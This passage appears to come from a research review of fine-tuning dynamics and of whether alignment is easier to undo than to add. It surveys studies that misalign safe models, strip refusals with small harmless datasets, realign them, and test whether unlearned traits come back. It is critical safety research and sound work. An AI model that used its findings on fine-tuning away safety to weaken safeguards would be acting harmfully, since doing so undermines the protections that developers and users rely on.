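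A behavior that starts above even odds causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model favors A over B with log-odds of 4, or about 98%. Raising A to 99% takes 45 units of time, and raising B to 99% takes 108. The gap of 63 is far larger than the 8 units of log-odds between the two starting points, because A has already covered much of the slow final stretch. The gap in time matches the gap in log-odds only when both behaviors start rare, and they can't both be rare if they are the only two options.

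This loss also changes the result for a matched dose. In the earlier toy model, every example added the same amount of evidence, so the prior's effect survived a first stage of any length. With this loss, the effect fades as the first stage gets longer. If the model that starts with log-odds of 4 for A (odds of 55 to 1) receives 100 units of training toward A, its log-odds for A rise to 5.0. The same dose toward B brings a second copy to 4.5 for B. Returning the two copies to even odds then takes 6.0 and 5.5 units, a difference of only half a unit.

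A real model predicts many tokens with shared weights, so its learning curve won't follow this formula exactly. But the basic problem remains whenever learning slows near the ceiling. An experimenter can avoid much of it by recording the whole curve instead of one stopping time.

### Curvature and the scale of the loss

Now suppose that one weight, θ, controls the behavior, and that each dataset has its own quadratic loss:

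L_A = (a/2)(θ − θ_A)²  and  L_B = (b/2)(θ − θ_B)²

The curvatures a and b set how steeply each loss rises away from its minimum. Under gradient flow, training toward B shrinks the remaining distance in proportion to e^(−bt). If D is the distance between the two minima, getting within a small distance ε of the target takes

t(A → B) = (1/b) ln(D/ε)  and  t(B → A) = (1/a) ln(D/ε)

The ratio is a/b, however far apart the minima are. With a = 4 and b = 1, leaving A takes four times as long as returning to it. This is the same ratio as the 400 and 100 examples for terseness, but here the model isn't biased toward either behavior.

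The steepness of the loss around A speeds up the model's return to A but doesn't slow its departure, because the loss on A's data has no effect once training toward B begins. The speed of the departure depends only on b.

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its curvature by the same constant. If an experimenter sums the loss over each answer's tokens instead of averaging it, a 400-token answer has twenty times the total loss of a 20-token answer with the same loss per token. With plain gradient descent, this alone could make long-windedness look much easier to learn. A separate learning rate for each direction would fix this in the one-weight example. But a network with many weights has a range of curvatures, and if the two losses have different ranges, changing the learning rate can't make them equivalent.

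### What Adam removes

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative of it. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and takes the step

Δθ = −η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 20 multiplies both m and √v by 20, so the step stays almost the same. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a practical example. Two of its training runs averaged the loss over all tokens instead of only the selected ones, which made it five times smaller, and Adam canceled the difference.

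Adam can also remove asymmetries caused by curvature. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) describes it as a soft version of a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. A pure sign method moves θ at constant speed, so the two trips between the quadratic minima take equally long whatever a and b are. It would also move a single logit to 99% in 8.6 units from −4 and 4.6 from 0, compared with 107.6 and 102.6 under gradient flow. Unlike a pure sign method, Adam slows down as gradients shrink, because v still contains the larger gradients from earlier steps. Even so, a ratio measured with plain gradient descent may not carry over to Adam, even with the same model and data.

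The cancellation requires gradients well above ε. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), once the gradients fall below ε, ε dominates and the scale of the loss matters again.

Adam cancels out the scale of the gradients only if that scale stays constant throughout the run. With a common setting, its running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If an experimenter keeps this average from the first task of a crossed design and the gradients on the second task are a tenth as large, Adam's steps will be little more than a tenth of their normal size for several hundred steps. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* avoids this by giving every copy of the model a fresh optimizer before the second task.

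Adam also doesn't make a model learn different kinds of data at the same speed within one run. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) trained a model on three artificial data sources whose losses had different scales. The model reached the target error in about 10 steps on the source with the largest scale, about 20 on the next and about 105 on the last. With a loss that removed the differences in scale, it took about 10 steps on all three. Inoculation experiments, which mix examples of different rules, could have the same problem.

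The number of examples may affect Adam's step size too. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) finds that when an image-and-text model is trained on only a few examples, Adam's denominator can be too small, which makes the steps too long even if they point in a good direction. Training one copy on 100 examples and another on 400 could therefore change the step size as well as the amount of data.

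### Clipping, weight decay and averaging

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit. With plain gradient descent, clipping at every step makes all the steps equally long, so the scale of the loss has no effect. With Adam, clipping can make the scale matter again, because Adam cancels a factor that is the same for every batch, but clipping shrinks large gradients more than small ones. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) describes two regimes for clipping applied to each example separately. The limit's exact value doesn't matter when it is below every gradient's size, but when it is higher, examples with larger gradients have more influence. Rescaling a loss can move a run from one regime to the other.

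Clipping can also slow training for every weight when only a few have large gradients. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of added parameters had very large gradients early in training. The other gradients were well below the limit, but clipping shrank the updates to every parameter. Because short answers tend to produce larger gradients, clipping would probably affect a terse run more than a long-winded one.

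Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero during training. In its older form, the experimenter adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and Adam normalizes the gradients of the penalty and the data loss together. Multiplying only the data loss by 20 makes the penalty one-twentieth as large relative to it. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. With AdamW, the scale of the loss cancels again, but a run that takes more steps also undergoes more decay.

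In LoRA training, weight decay pulls the model toward the weights it had before the adapter was added. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) shows that multiplying each of the adapter's two matrices by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)². In the second leg of a crossed design, decay pulls toward the original model's behavior if the experimenter keeps training the same adapter, and toward the behavior learned in the first leg if the experimenter merges that adapter into the weights and starts a new one. The effect is usually small, though. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, 1,000 steps of decay remove only about 2% of the adapter's contribution.

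Averaging matters more for terseness, because averaging within each answer first gives each token of a long answer less weight, which can favor short answers. In an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each token's gradient is 0.25 in a short answer and 0.14 in a longer one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) averages over all tokens instead, because its model has to learn to answer both briefly and at length. Adam cancels the difference if every answer in a run has the same length, since it is then a constant factor, but not if lengths vary.

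*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) gives an exact example. A model produces a one-token answer with probability p and a two-token answer with probability 1 − p, and then trains on its own samples. If the loss is the sum over tokens, the expected gradient is zero, because the samples already match the model. Dividing each answer's loss by its length halves the push toward the longer answer and leaves an average push of

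p(1 − p)/2

toward the shorter one. At p = 0.5 this is 0.125. The model becomes terser although nothing in the data favors terseness, and an experimenter could mistake this for a natural tendency to return to short answers.

### The choice of objective

The standard loss, −log p, puts strong pressure on a model to learn answers it considers unlikely. Other objectives put much less. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared objectives from the family

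f_α(p) = (1 − p^α)/α

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes the standard loss, −log p. With α = 1 it is 1 − p, so minimizing it raises the average probability of the correct token. The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.001, this is about 1 under the standard loss and about 0.001 when α = 1.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found across eight models and seven domains that the best objective depended on how strong the model's prior was. Their rough measure of the prior was the average probability that the model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. This was 0.76 to 0.81 for two models on mathematics, about 0.50 on medical questions, and about 0.01 on puzzles that ask the model to read words drawn with text characters. On mathematics, switching from −log p to 1 − p raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average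 score from 17.00% to 32.75%. On medical questions, the two objectives performed about equally well. On the puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model got 35.20% exactly right with −log p and none with 1 − p, according to the paper's first version.

These are final scores, not learning speeds, but the same gradients show what a change of objective could do to a measured asymmetry. With 1 − p as the loss, the single logit follows dz/dt = p(1 − p), and the time becomes

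t = (e^(−z₀) − e^(−z₁)) + 2(z₁ − z₀) + (e^(z₁) − e^(z₀))

| Starting log-odds | Time to 50% with −log p | Time to 50% with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | 63 |
| −8 | 9 | 2,997 |

Suppose that after the first leg of a crossed design, the terse copy favors terseness by 8 units of log-odds and the long-winded copy favors long-windedness by 4. Under the standard loss, the terse copy takes 1.8 times as long as the long-winded copy to reach even odds. Under the other loss, it takes 48 times as long, even though the starting preferences are the same under both losses.

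Reinforcement learning can behave like the second column. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) shows that in basic reward-based training, the probability of an action scales its update, so unlikely actions change much more slowly than in supervised training. A model also has to produce a behavior before it can earn a reward, and at log-odds of −8 it does so about once in 3,000 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could therefore give very different asymmetries for the same pair of traits.

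DPO's reference model raises another difficulty. If z is the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and z_ref is the same quantity in the reference model, the loss is

−log σ(β(z − z_ref))

where β is a setting chosen by the experimenter. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss a model must reach before it ranks the preferred answer first depends on how strongly the reference model favored the other one. With β = 0.1, for example, the required loss is 0.51 if the reference log-odds are −4, but 0.37 if they are −8. Stopping both runs at a loss of 0.5 would raise the log-odds by about 4.3 in each. One model would then choose the preferred answer 58% of the time and the other 2.5%, despite their identical losses.

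### Training history

The formulas so far depend on where a model is when training starts, but not on how it got there. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested whether the path matters by training 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. One path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen ran both paths with five random seeds and scored the models by how much more probability they gave to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

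| Test | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Models that had trained at the higher β did worse, although both paths ended at the same β. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for a system whose state depends on its history. But the path through the higher β also had twice as many steps, and the experiment had no control with 400 steps at β = 0.01. The extra training alone could explain the difference.

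The statistics are weak too. The logic score comes from three test questions, and the score for resisting false claims from two. A second test of the logic result, using only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625. That is the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, so this test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Pollanen describes the loss as irreversible, but the experiment shows only that another 200 steps did not reverse it.

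Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language at a time. After every rotation, they trained a temporary copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, learning other languages usually helped with Vietnamese, especially in the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

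Larger models kept their plasticity longer. Extrapolating from their results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict that a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred examples is far too short to cause this loss by itself.

On some tasks, however, learning can slow much sooner. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed. Later checkpoints learned mathematics, coding and general question answering more slowly, but showed no comparable slowdown on PubMed itself. The slowdown came partly from the readout, the final layer that turns activations into scores for each token. Restoring the readout to its original state recovered some of the lost speed.

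Loss of plasticity could therefore make the second leg of a crossed design slower than training from the original model, whichever behavior comes second. If it slowed both directions equally, the difference between them would still be informative. But under a matched criterion, the two first legs can differ a lot in length, and the copy with the longer first leg may learn its second behavior more slowly just because it has already trained more.

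Earlier training can also speed up later learning. *Prior Action Control* includes an experiment with 16 pairs of small models. The two models in each pair were copies that trained on identical answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but one copy's rewards always followed a particular answer, while the other's were unrelated to the answers. When both copies then learned a new task, the first gained 8.67 percentage points more on average over the early measurements, and it gained more in every pair.

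In a related experiment where the copies chose their own answers, the study tested whether such an advantage came from the copies' starting probabilities or from how far each training step moved them. In simulations that used a linear approximation of each copy, differences in starting probabilities alone predicted an advantage of between −1.44 and 0.38 points across four targets, while the real advantage was between 3.27 and 5.39. When the simulations also included how each copy responded to a training step, the predictions came close to the real results.

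The single-logit formula leaves out this response. A simple correction is

dz/dt = k / (1 + e^z)

where k is how strongly a training step moves the log-odds in a given copy. Doubling k halves every time in the first table. Two copies with the same log-odds can therefore learn at different speeds.

The evidence for this comes from small models playing simple text games, but it suggests another way a crossed experiment could go wrong. *Prior Action Control* proposes, but does not test, that less reliable rewards leave a model slower to learn later. An experimenter using reinforcement learning in the first leg might reward terseness with a word count, which can be very reliable, and long, thorough answers with a judge model, which may be inconsistent. If the proposal is right, the terse copy would then learn long-windedness faster than the long-winded copy learned terseness, and terseness would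 look shallow because its rewards were more reliable.

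## Is alignment training easier to undo than to add?

In a 2025 paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference, Ji and colleagues concluded that alignment training is easier to undo than to add. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return a model to the behavior it learned in pretraining. Elasticity combines rebound, the quick return described earlier, with resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. They expect a model to rebound faster the more alignment training it has had.

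In later experiments, a short round of alignment training was also quick to undo in a pretrained model. But misalignment was quick to undo too, and models that developers had already made safe usually returned to safe behavior easily.

### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. They write every answer in a dataset as a string of 0s and 1s, so that each answer is a path through a branching tree. A model of limited size captures only the top levels of the tree, and they assume that a larger model captures more. As with description length, compressing a dataset well means having a low loss on it.

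A model trained on several datasets has one code for all of them, fitted to a mixture in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. For example, if the pretraining data contain a million relevant answers, 10% of them refusals, and the alignment data contain 1,000, 90% of them refusals, then refusals make up 10.08% of the mixture.

The elasticity theorem describes what happens when a small third dataset joins the mixture:

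dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates for the pretraining data and the alignment data, and k and l are the sizes of the pretraining data and the new data, each divided by the size of the alignment data. Θ means the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. In the example k is 1,000, so the rate for the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further and a small dataset behaves like the softer spring.

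The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and very unequal in size. It also assumes that answer frequencies in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

A bigger problem is that the theorem treats the training data as a mixture with no order, so it leaves out the large effect fine-tuning has because it comes last. In the example, the ideal compressor would refuse 10.08% of the time after alignment, almost as if no alignment had taken place. A real model that trained on the 1,000 alignment answers last could easily refuse most of the time.

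The direction of the change is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues define the normalized rate as log M − γ, where γ is the compressed length divided by the original length and M is the number of endpoints in the tree. They derive that this rate rises for both datasets and interpret the rise as damage. But by their definition, a rise means that γ has fallen, so compression has improved. An improvement makes sense for the alignment data in this model, because unrelated new data dilute the pretraining data that dominate the mixture. The theorem therefore suggests that the fit to a small dataset is more sensitive, but evidence that further training undoes alignment has to come from experiments.

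### The crossed experiment

The evidence for resistance is the crossed experiment described earlier, in which the later of two checkpoints trains on the earlier one's answers (backward) and the earlier one trains on the later one's (forward). Ji and colleagues compared three checkpoints from each fine-tuning run, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B and three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that test truthfulness) and BeaverTails (safety). These are some of the 27 results:

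| Model and dataset | Checkpoints | Backward loss | Forward loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 0.0429 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.2540 | 0.2573 | 0.0033 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 | 0.0961 |
| Llama 2 13B, TruthfulQA | 1 and 3 | 0.1825 | 0.2429 | 0.0604 |
| Llama 2 13B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 | 0.0007 |

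The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. These are not independent, since they come from nine combinations of model and dataset and share checkpoints, but chance is still unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The gap was smallest on the safety data, BeaverTails, where resistance to alignment would matter most. It averaged 0.014 there, compared with 0.025 on TruthfulQA and 0.039 on Alpaca.

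Both directions use the same training method and fresh prompts, which are useful controls, and the result holds for three models and three kinds of data. But the paper gives a single loss for each run, without repeats or error bars, so a gap of 0.0007 means little. It also omits the starting losses. If the later checkpoint already predicted the earlier one's answers well before training, its low loss could reflect that rather than faster learning.

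The losses also include the entropy floors, which could account for the whole gap. But if the later checkpoints wrote the more predictable answers, the true asymmetry would be larger than reported. The average gap was 0.041 for checkpoints 1 and 3 and 0.018 for neighboring checkpoints. This fits a pull toward pretraining that grows with distance, but it also fits a difference in predictability, because checkpoints further apart probably write answers that differ more.

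Both checkpoints are fine-tuned models, so even a real asymmetry would show only that a model returns easily to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. It would not show whether this happens because that stage is closer to pretraining.

### The rebound experiments

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of one behavior, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one task, the models continued film reviews, first positive and then negative. In the other, they learned from safe answers and then unsafe ones. Separate models scored the outputs for positive sentiment or safety.

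Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster after a small number of negative examples. They ended up scoring lower than models with less positive training. The scores then leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound, when the model is far from its pretraining behavior, and the slower change that followed to resistance, when it is close.

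Learning under the standard loss slows down as a model adapts, so a fast fall followed by a slow one is not strong evidence by itself. The crossing of the curves is stronger evidence. In the single-logit model of training, a copy that starts with a higher score can never drop below one that starts lower, so the extra positive training must have changed something besides the starting score.

Training first on 10,000 positive reviews may have strengthened the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior, as Ji and colleagues believe. But it also taught the model a lot about writing film reviews, which could have helped it learn to write negative ones. Training first on the same number of neutral reviews would have separated these explanations.

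Rebound grew with model size among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded. Rebound also grew with pretraining data among checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and again from 2 to 3 trillion. Both trends fit the theory, which predicts that a model returns more strongly to its pretrained behavior when its pretraining dataset is larger. They would also appear if larger models and models pretrained on more data learned any new behavior from fewer examples.

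Ji and colleagues found rebound on the film reviews both when they used DPO for the second stage and when they reversed the order, training on negative reviews first. The reversed runs show that rebound isn't specific to good behavior. If a pretrained model writes a mixture of positive and negative reviews, training in either direction moves it away from that mixture, and the opposite training initially brings it back.

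### Rebound without a memory of pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of an aligned answer. They split the change into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on what the model already does. In the simplest version, where training on one token's score doesn't affect the others, the rebound force at a given point in an answer is

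−π⁺ Σᵢ (π̃ᵢ⁺)² + π⁻ Σᵢ (π̃ᵢ⁻)²

π⁺ is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned, and π⁻ is the probability that it won't. π̃ᵢ⁺ is the probability that the next token is i, given that the answer turns out aligned, and π̃ᵢ⁻ is the same for misaligned answers. Each sum measures narrowness. It equals 1 if there is only one possible next token and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones.

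Suppose a model is aligned 90% of the time and starts every aligned answer with the same word, while its misaligned answers start with one of ten equally likely words. The rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89, a strong push away from alignment. If the aligned answers also had ten equally likely first words, the force would be only −0.08. If the model were then aligned only 10% of the time, still with ten equally likely first words for each kind of answer, the force would be +0.08, a push toward alignment.

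The formula uses only the model's current probabilities and no information about pretraining, so a model could rebound without any lasting bias toward its starting state. The derivation holds only for small training steps and assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable.

Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in a language model, so they tested whether models behave as the formula predicts. They used pretrained models that had received only basic instruction training. When they made models safe and then trained them on unsafe answers, safety quickly fell back to its original level. Misalignment fell just as abruptly in models they had made misaligned and then trained on harmless answers. The return was rapid however long the first stage lasted, which gives little support to the idea that deeper alignment makes the rebound faster.

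The variety of the training data did matter. Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower levels of safety, and they lost safety faster from the same starting level, even when the second stage used ordinary Alpaca instructions unrelated to safety. If an experiment teaches safety with templated refusals and harm with varied answers, safety could therefore be easier to undo because of the templates.

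### Repeated misalignment and realignment

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six training methods to misalign four open models that developers had already trained to be safe (Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral), and then realigned Llama and Gemma. They scored each model by the share of 1,900 unsafe questions it answered unsafely, as judged by a majority of three other models.

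Before this training, the average unsafety score was 29%. The most effective misalignment method raised it to 75%, but DPO raised it to only 42%. DPO was generally the most effective method for realignment, although it made Llama somewhat worse at general tasks. An experimenter who used only DPO might conclude that safety is hard to remove and easy to restore, but could easily conclude the opposite after using only the strongest misalignment method.

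The data also differed between directions. For misalignment, Zhang and colleagues paired explicit unsafe answers with templated refusals, which gives a clear and repetitive signal. The realignment data came from human preference datasets, in which the preferred answer only has to be safer than the rejected one. Some Gemma models that had resisted misalignment became less safe after realignment. Gemma began with an unsafety score of 2%, so the preferred answers may have been less careful than its own.

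Zhang and colleagues then put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. Both kinds of training became a little less effective each round, so the model ended up less unsafe after misalignment and less safe after realignment than it had in the round before. With a different realignment dataset, the first realignment lowered the score only from 74% to 63%. The score later settled at about 77%, whichever kind of training had come last.

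In the test that came closest to a matched comparison, they used one dataset for both directions and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Realignment worked better than with either of the other datasets, so part of its earlier weakness came from the data. But the effect of training in each direction still weakened over the rounds, and the two scores converged.

A constant pull toward safety, or toward harm, should make training easier in one direction and harder in the other. Here both directions became harder, which looks more like a general loss of responsiveness after repeated training. Even with the swap, the two directions aren't fully equivalent, because the training method also teaches the model to imitate the preferred answer, which is a refusal in one direction and a detailed harmful answer in the other. The repeated rounds used only one model and one training method.

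### Realignment from almost any source

Askin and colleagues tested many more combinations, with one round of training in each direction. Their 12 datasets combine three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each of three models, they misaligned 12 copies, one on each dataset, and then realigned every copy on each of the 12 datasets separately, giving 144 combinations per model. Both stages used the same settings and number of examples, and the second stage used a fresh adapter.

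Misalignment spread unevenly across tasks and was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on. For example, a copy misaligned on tutoring gave more bad answers to tutoring questions than a copy misaligned on critique did. Realignment depended much less on the task. It usually brought misalignment close to zero, even when the realignment data differed from the original misalignment data in both domain and task.

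Measured by breadth, good behavior looks more deeply embedded in these models than bad behavior. But some of the evenness may be a floor effect, because differences between tasks are hard to see when rates are near zero. The grid also shows no clear asymmetry in speed. After training on misaligned examples, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 had average misalignment rates of 52.1% and 46.5% on the 12 test sets. Training on the same number of aligned examples then reduced misalignment on a broader test.

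In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safe models on harmless data and found that a small number of examples can remove or restore safety. Only 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples then restored the refusals. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could reduce harmful answers by 50% without any training.

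Guo and colleagues also decoded the models' intermediate activations into words. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. They conclude that the training disrupts the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, but leaves the recognition largely intact. This kind of safety is easy to remove and very easy to restore. The ratio between the number of examples needed to remove it and the number needed to restore it would describe it badly, because both numbers are small.

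### What might be pulling the model back?

Some later work on released models supports Ji and colleagues' explanation that models are pulled back toward pretraining. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model: the pretrained model, the developer's instruction-trained version, and a copy of that version fine-tuned on insecure code. The insecure-code model differed from the instruction-trained one in ways that suggested its alignment had eroded, and Giordani proposed that this erosion lets the original, unaligned behavior re-emerge.

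In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how close safe models moved to their pretrained versions when fine-tuned on 3,000 harmless examples. They chose examples that either produced large gradients or had gradients close to the median. Qwen 2.5 ended up closer to its pretrained version with the large-gradient examples than with the median-gradient ones (a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18) and further from its aligned version (0.25 compared with 0.17). Attacks on it also succeeded more often (18.4% compared with 5.8%). The distances for Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern, but it stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one with both sets of examples.

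These differences may have more to do with format than with safety. Bach and colleagues describe the large-gradient examples as format mismatches, mainly tasks whose very short answers differ from the aligned model's long-winded style. Learning to answer briefly could make a model resemble its pretrained version without any particular tendency to revert. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights, and found modest correlations in the last layer, between 0.18 and 0.41, and none in the middle layers.

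A pull back toward pretrained behavior is a weaker explanation for how easily released models recover their alignment. If pretraining makes models resist safe behavior, realigning a misaligned model should be harder than misaligning it, but Askin et al. and Guo et al. found realignment easy.

Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training before release may be responsible, which amounts to a pull toward the released model's defaults. That would explain why aligned data from almost any source worked, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' results less well. The released Llama 3.1 had an unsafety score of 35%, but after repeated training in both directions with one dataset, it settled at about 77%. The pull toward safe defaults also can't be very strong if 100 harmless examples can overcome it, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

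Mismatched data could explain many of the asymmetries, including the gap in Ji and colleagues' crossed experiment and the different results from Zhang and colleagues' realignment datasets. It doesn't readily explain why rebound appears in both training orders, for film reviews as well as safety.

The simplest explanation for most of these results is that a short round of fine-tuning is easy to reverse, whether it aligned a pretrained model or misaligned a safe one. Ji and colleagues' 27 comparisons may show an additional bias toward the earlier state. Subtracting the entropy floors would show how much of that bias is real.

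## What does quick relearning show about a trait that seemed to be gone?

Quick relearning shows that some trace of the trait remained, if a comparable model that never had the trait learns it more slowly. Psychologists have used this kind of evidence to study human memory since the nineteenth century.

Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), wanted to measure what is left of a memory that no longer comes to mind. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited for between about 20 minutes and a month, and timed himself learning the same lists again. The measure he used is now called savings:

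savings = (L − L_t) / L

L is the time it takes to learn a list from nothing, and L_t is the time it takes to relearn it after a delay t. Savings are 0 if the earlier learning doesn't help and 1 if the learner still knows the whole list. Savings may be above 0 even if the learner can't recall anything on the list.

Ebbinghaus needed about half the original time to relearn a list after an hour, about two thirds after a day, and about four fifths after a month, a savings of a fifth. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one subject who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

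In another experiment, Ebbinghaus went through six lists a fixed number of times, then studied them the next day until he could recite them perfectly once. Murre and Chessa (2022) reprint his times in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*. He needed 1,270 seconds without earlier practice and 863 seconds after 32 repetitions the day before. The savings were (1,270 − 863) / 1,270, or 32%.

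| Repetitions the day before | Learning time the next day | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 seconds | 0% |
| 8 | 1,167 seconds | 8% |
| 32 | 863 seconds | 32% |
| 64 | 454 seconds | 64% |

More practice gave larger savings here, but it does not if the learner first practices until reaching a fixed criterion. Murre and Chessa prove this for a learner whose memory strengthens at a constant rate. If the original learning took time L and a fraction f of the strength survives the delay, rebuilding the rest takes (1 − f)L. The savings are then exactly f, whatever L was. With f at 0.2, a memory that took 1,000 seconds to build takes 800 to rebuild, and one that took 100 takes 80. Savings are 20% in both cases, although the first memory was ten times as strong. Savings in this design measure what share of a memory has survived, but not how strong it was at first.

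The proof depends on the constant rate, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well but probably doesn't fit a neural network. In the single-logit model of training, suppose a behavior starts at log-odds of −4, training makes it common, and later training pushes it down to −2, a probability of 12%. Bringing it back to 50% takes 2.9 units of time instead of the original 5.0, a savings of 42%. Bringing it back to 90% takes 13.1 instead of 15.2, a savings of 14%. The same remnant produces three times the savings at the lower threshold, so savings for two traits are comparable only if both use the same threshold.

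### The baseline for a relearning test

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers might use it to remove private records or dangerous knowledge. The usual check is to ask the model questions about the removed material. A stricter check, called a relearning test, is to fine-tune the model on a little of that material and measure how quickly the rest comes back.

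Fast recovery alone is weak evidence that the trait was still present, because the material may be easy for any model to learn. A network that can already recognize nine kinds of object may need only a few photographs to learn a tenth. The original training time is a poor value for L, since the model was learning everything else at the same time. A better value is how long a model trained in the same way, but without the removed data, takes to learn the material. This follows Ebbinghaus's definition, which compares relearning with the work needed when no trace exists.

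Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this comparison with networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They used several unlearning methods to remove one class, and trained ten other networks without it. They then fine-tuned both groups on five photographs from the missing class and counted the epochs (passes through the training examples) until accuracy on new photographs of that class reached 90%.

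| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | never | – |

Before relearning, SSD and POUR-D had both reduced accuracy on the missing class to about zero. Their savings were about 35% and 66% respectively, using the middle of each range. These figures come from only a few runs, but the ranges don't overlap with the baseline. They also leave out the three untaught networks that never reached 90%, which makes the savings look smaller than they were.

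SCRUB recovered fastest, but this is not good evidence of a hidden memory. Its scores match those of a network that labels every photograph as the missing class, which would pass the 90% threshold while getting every other class wrong.

Amnesiac raises the opposite problem, since its networks did worse than most of those that had never seen the class. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) found something similar in image generators. Mandal and Gottwald removed the digit 1 from one model and male faces from another, fine-tuned each on 20 of the removed images for 50 steps, and measured how much more often it generated the removed kind of image. They divided this increase by the increase in a model trained without those images, so a score of 1 means the unlearned model responded to fine-tuning like one that had never seen them.

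With UNO, the paper's own method, the score was 1.357 for faces and 0.270 for digits. The other methods also scored above 1 for faces and below 1 for digits. Each score comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so the exact values are uncertain.

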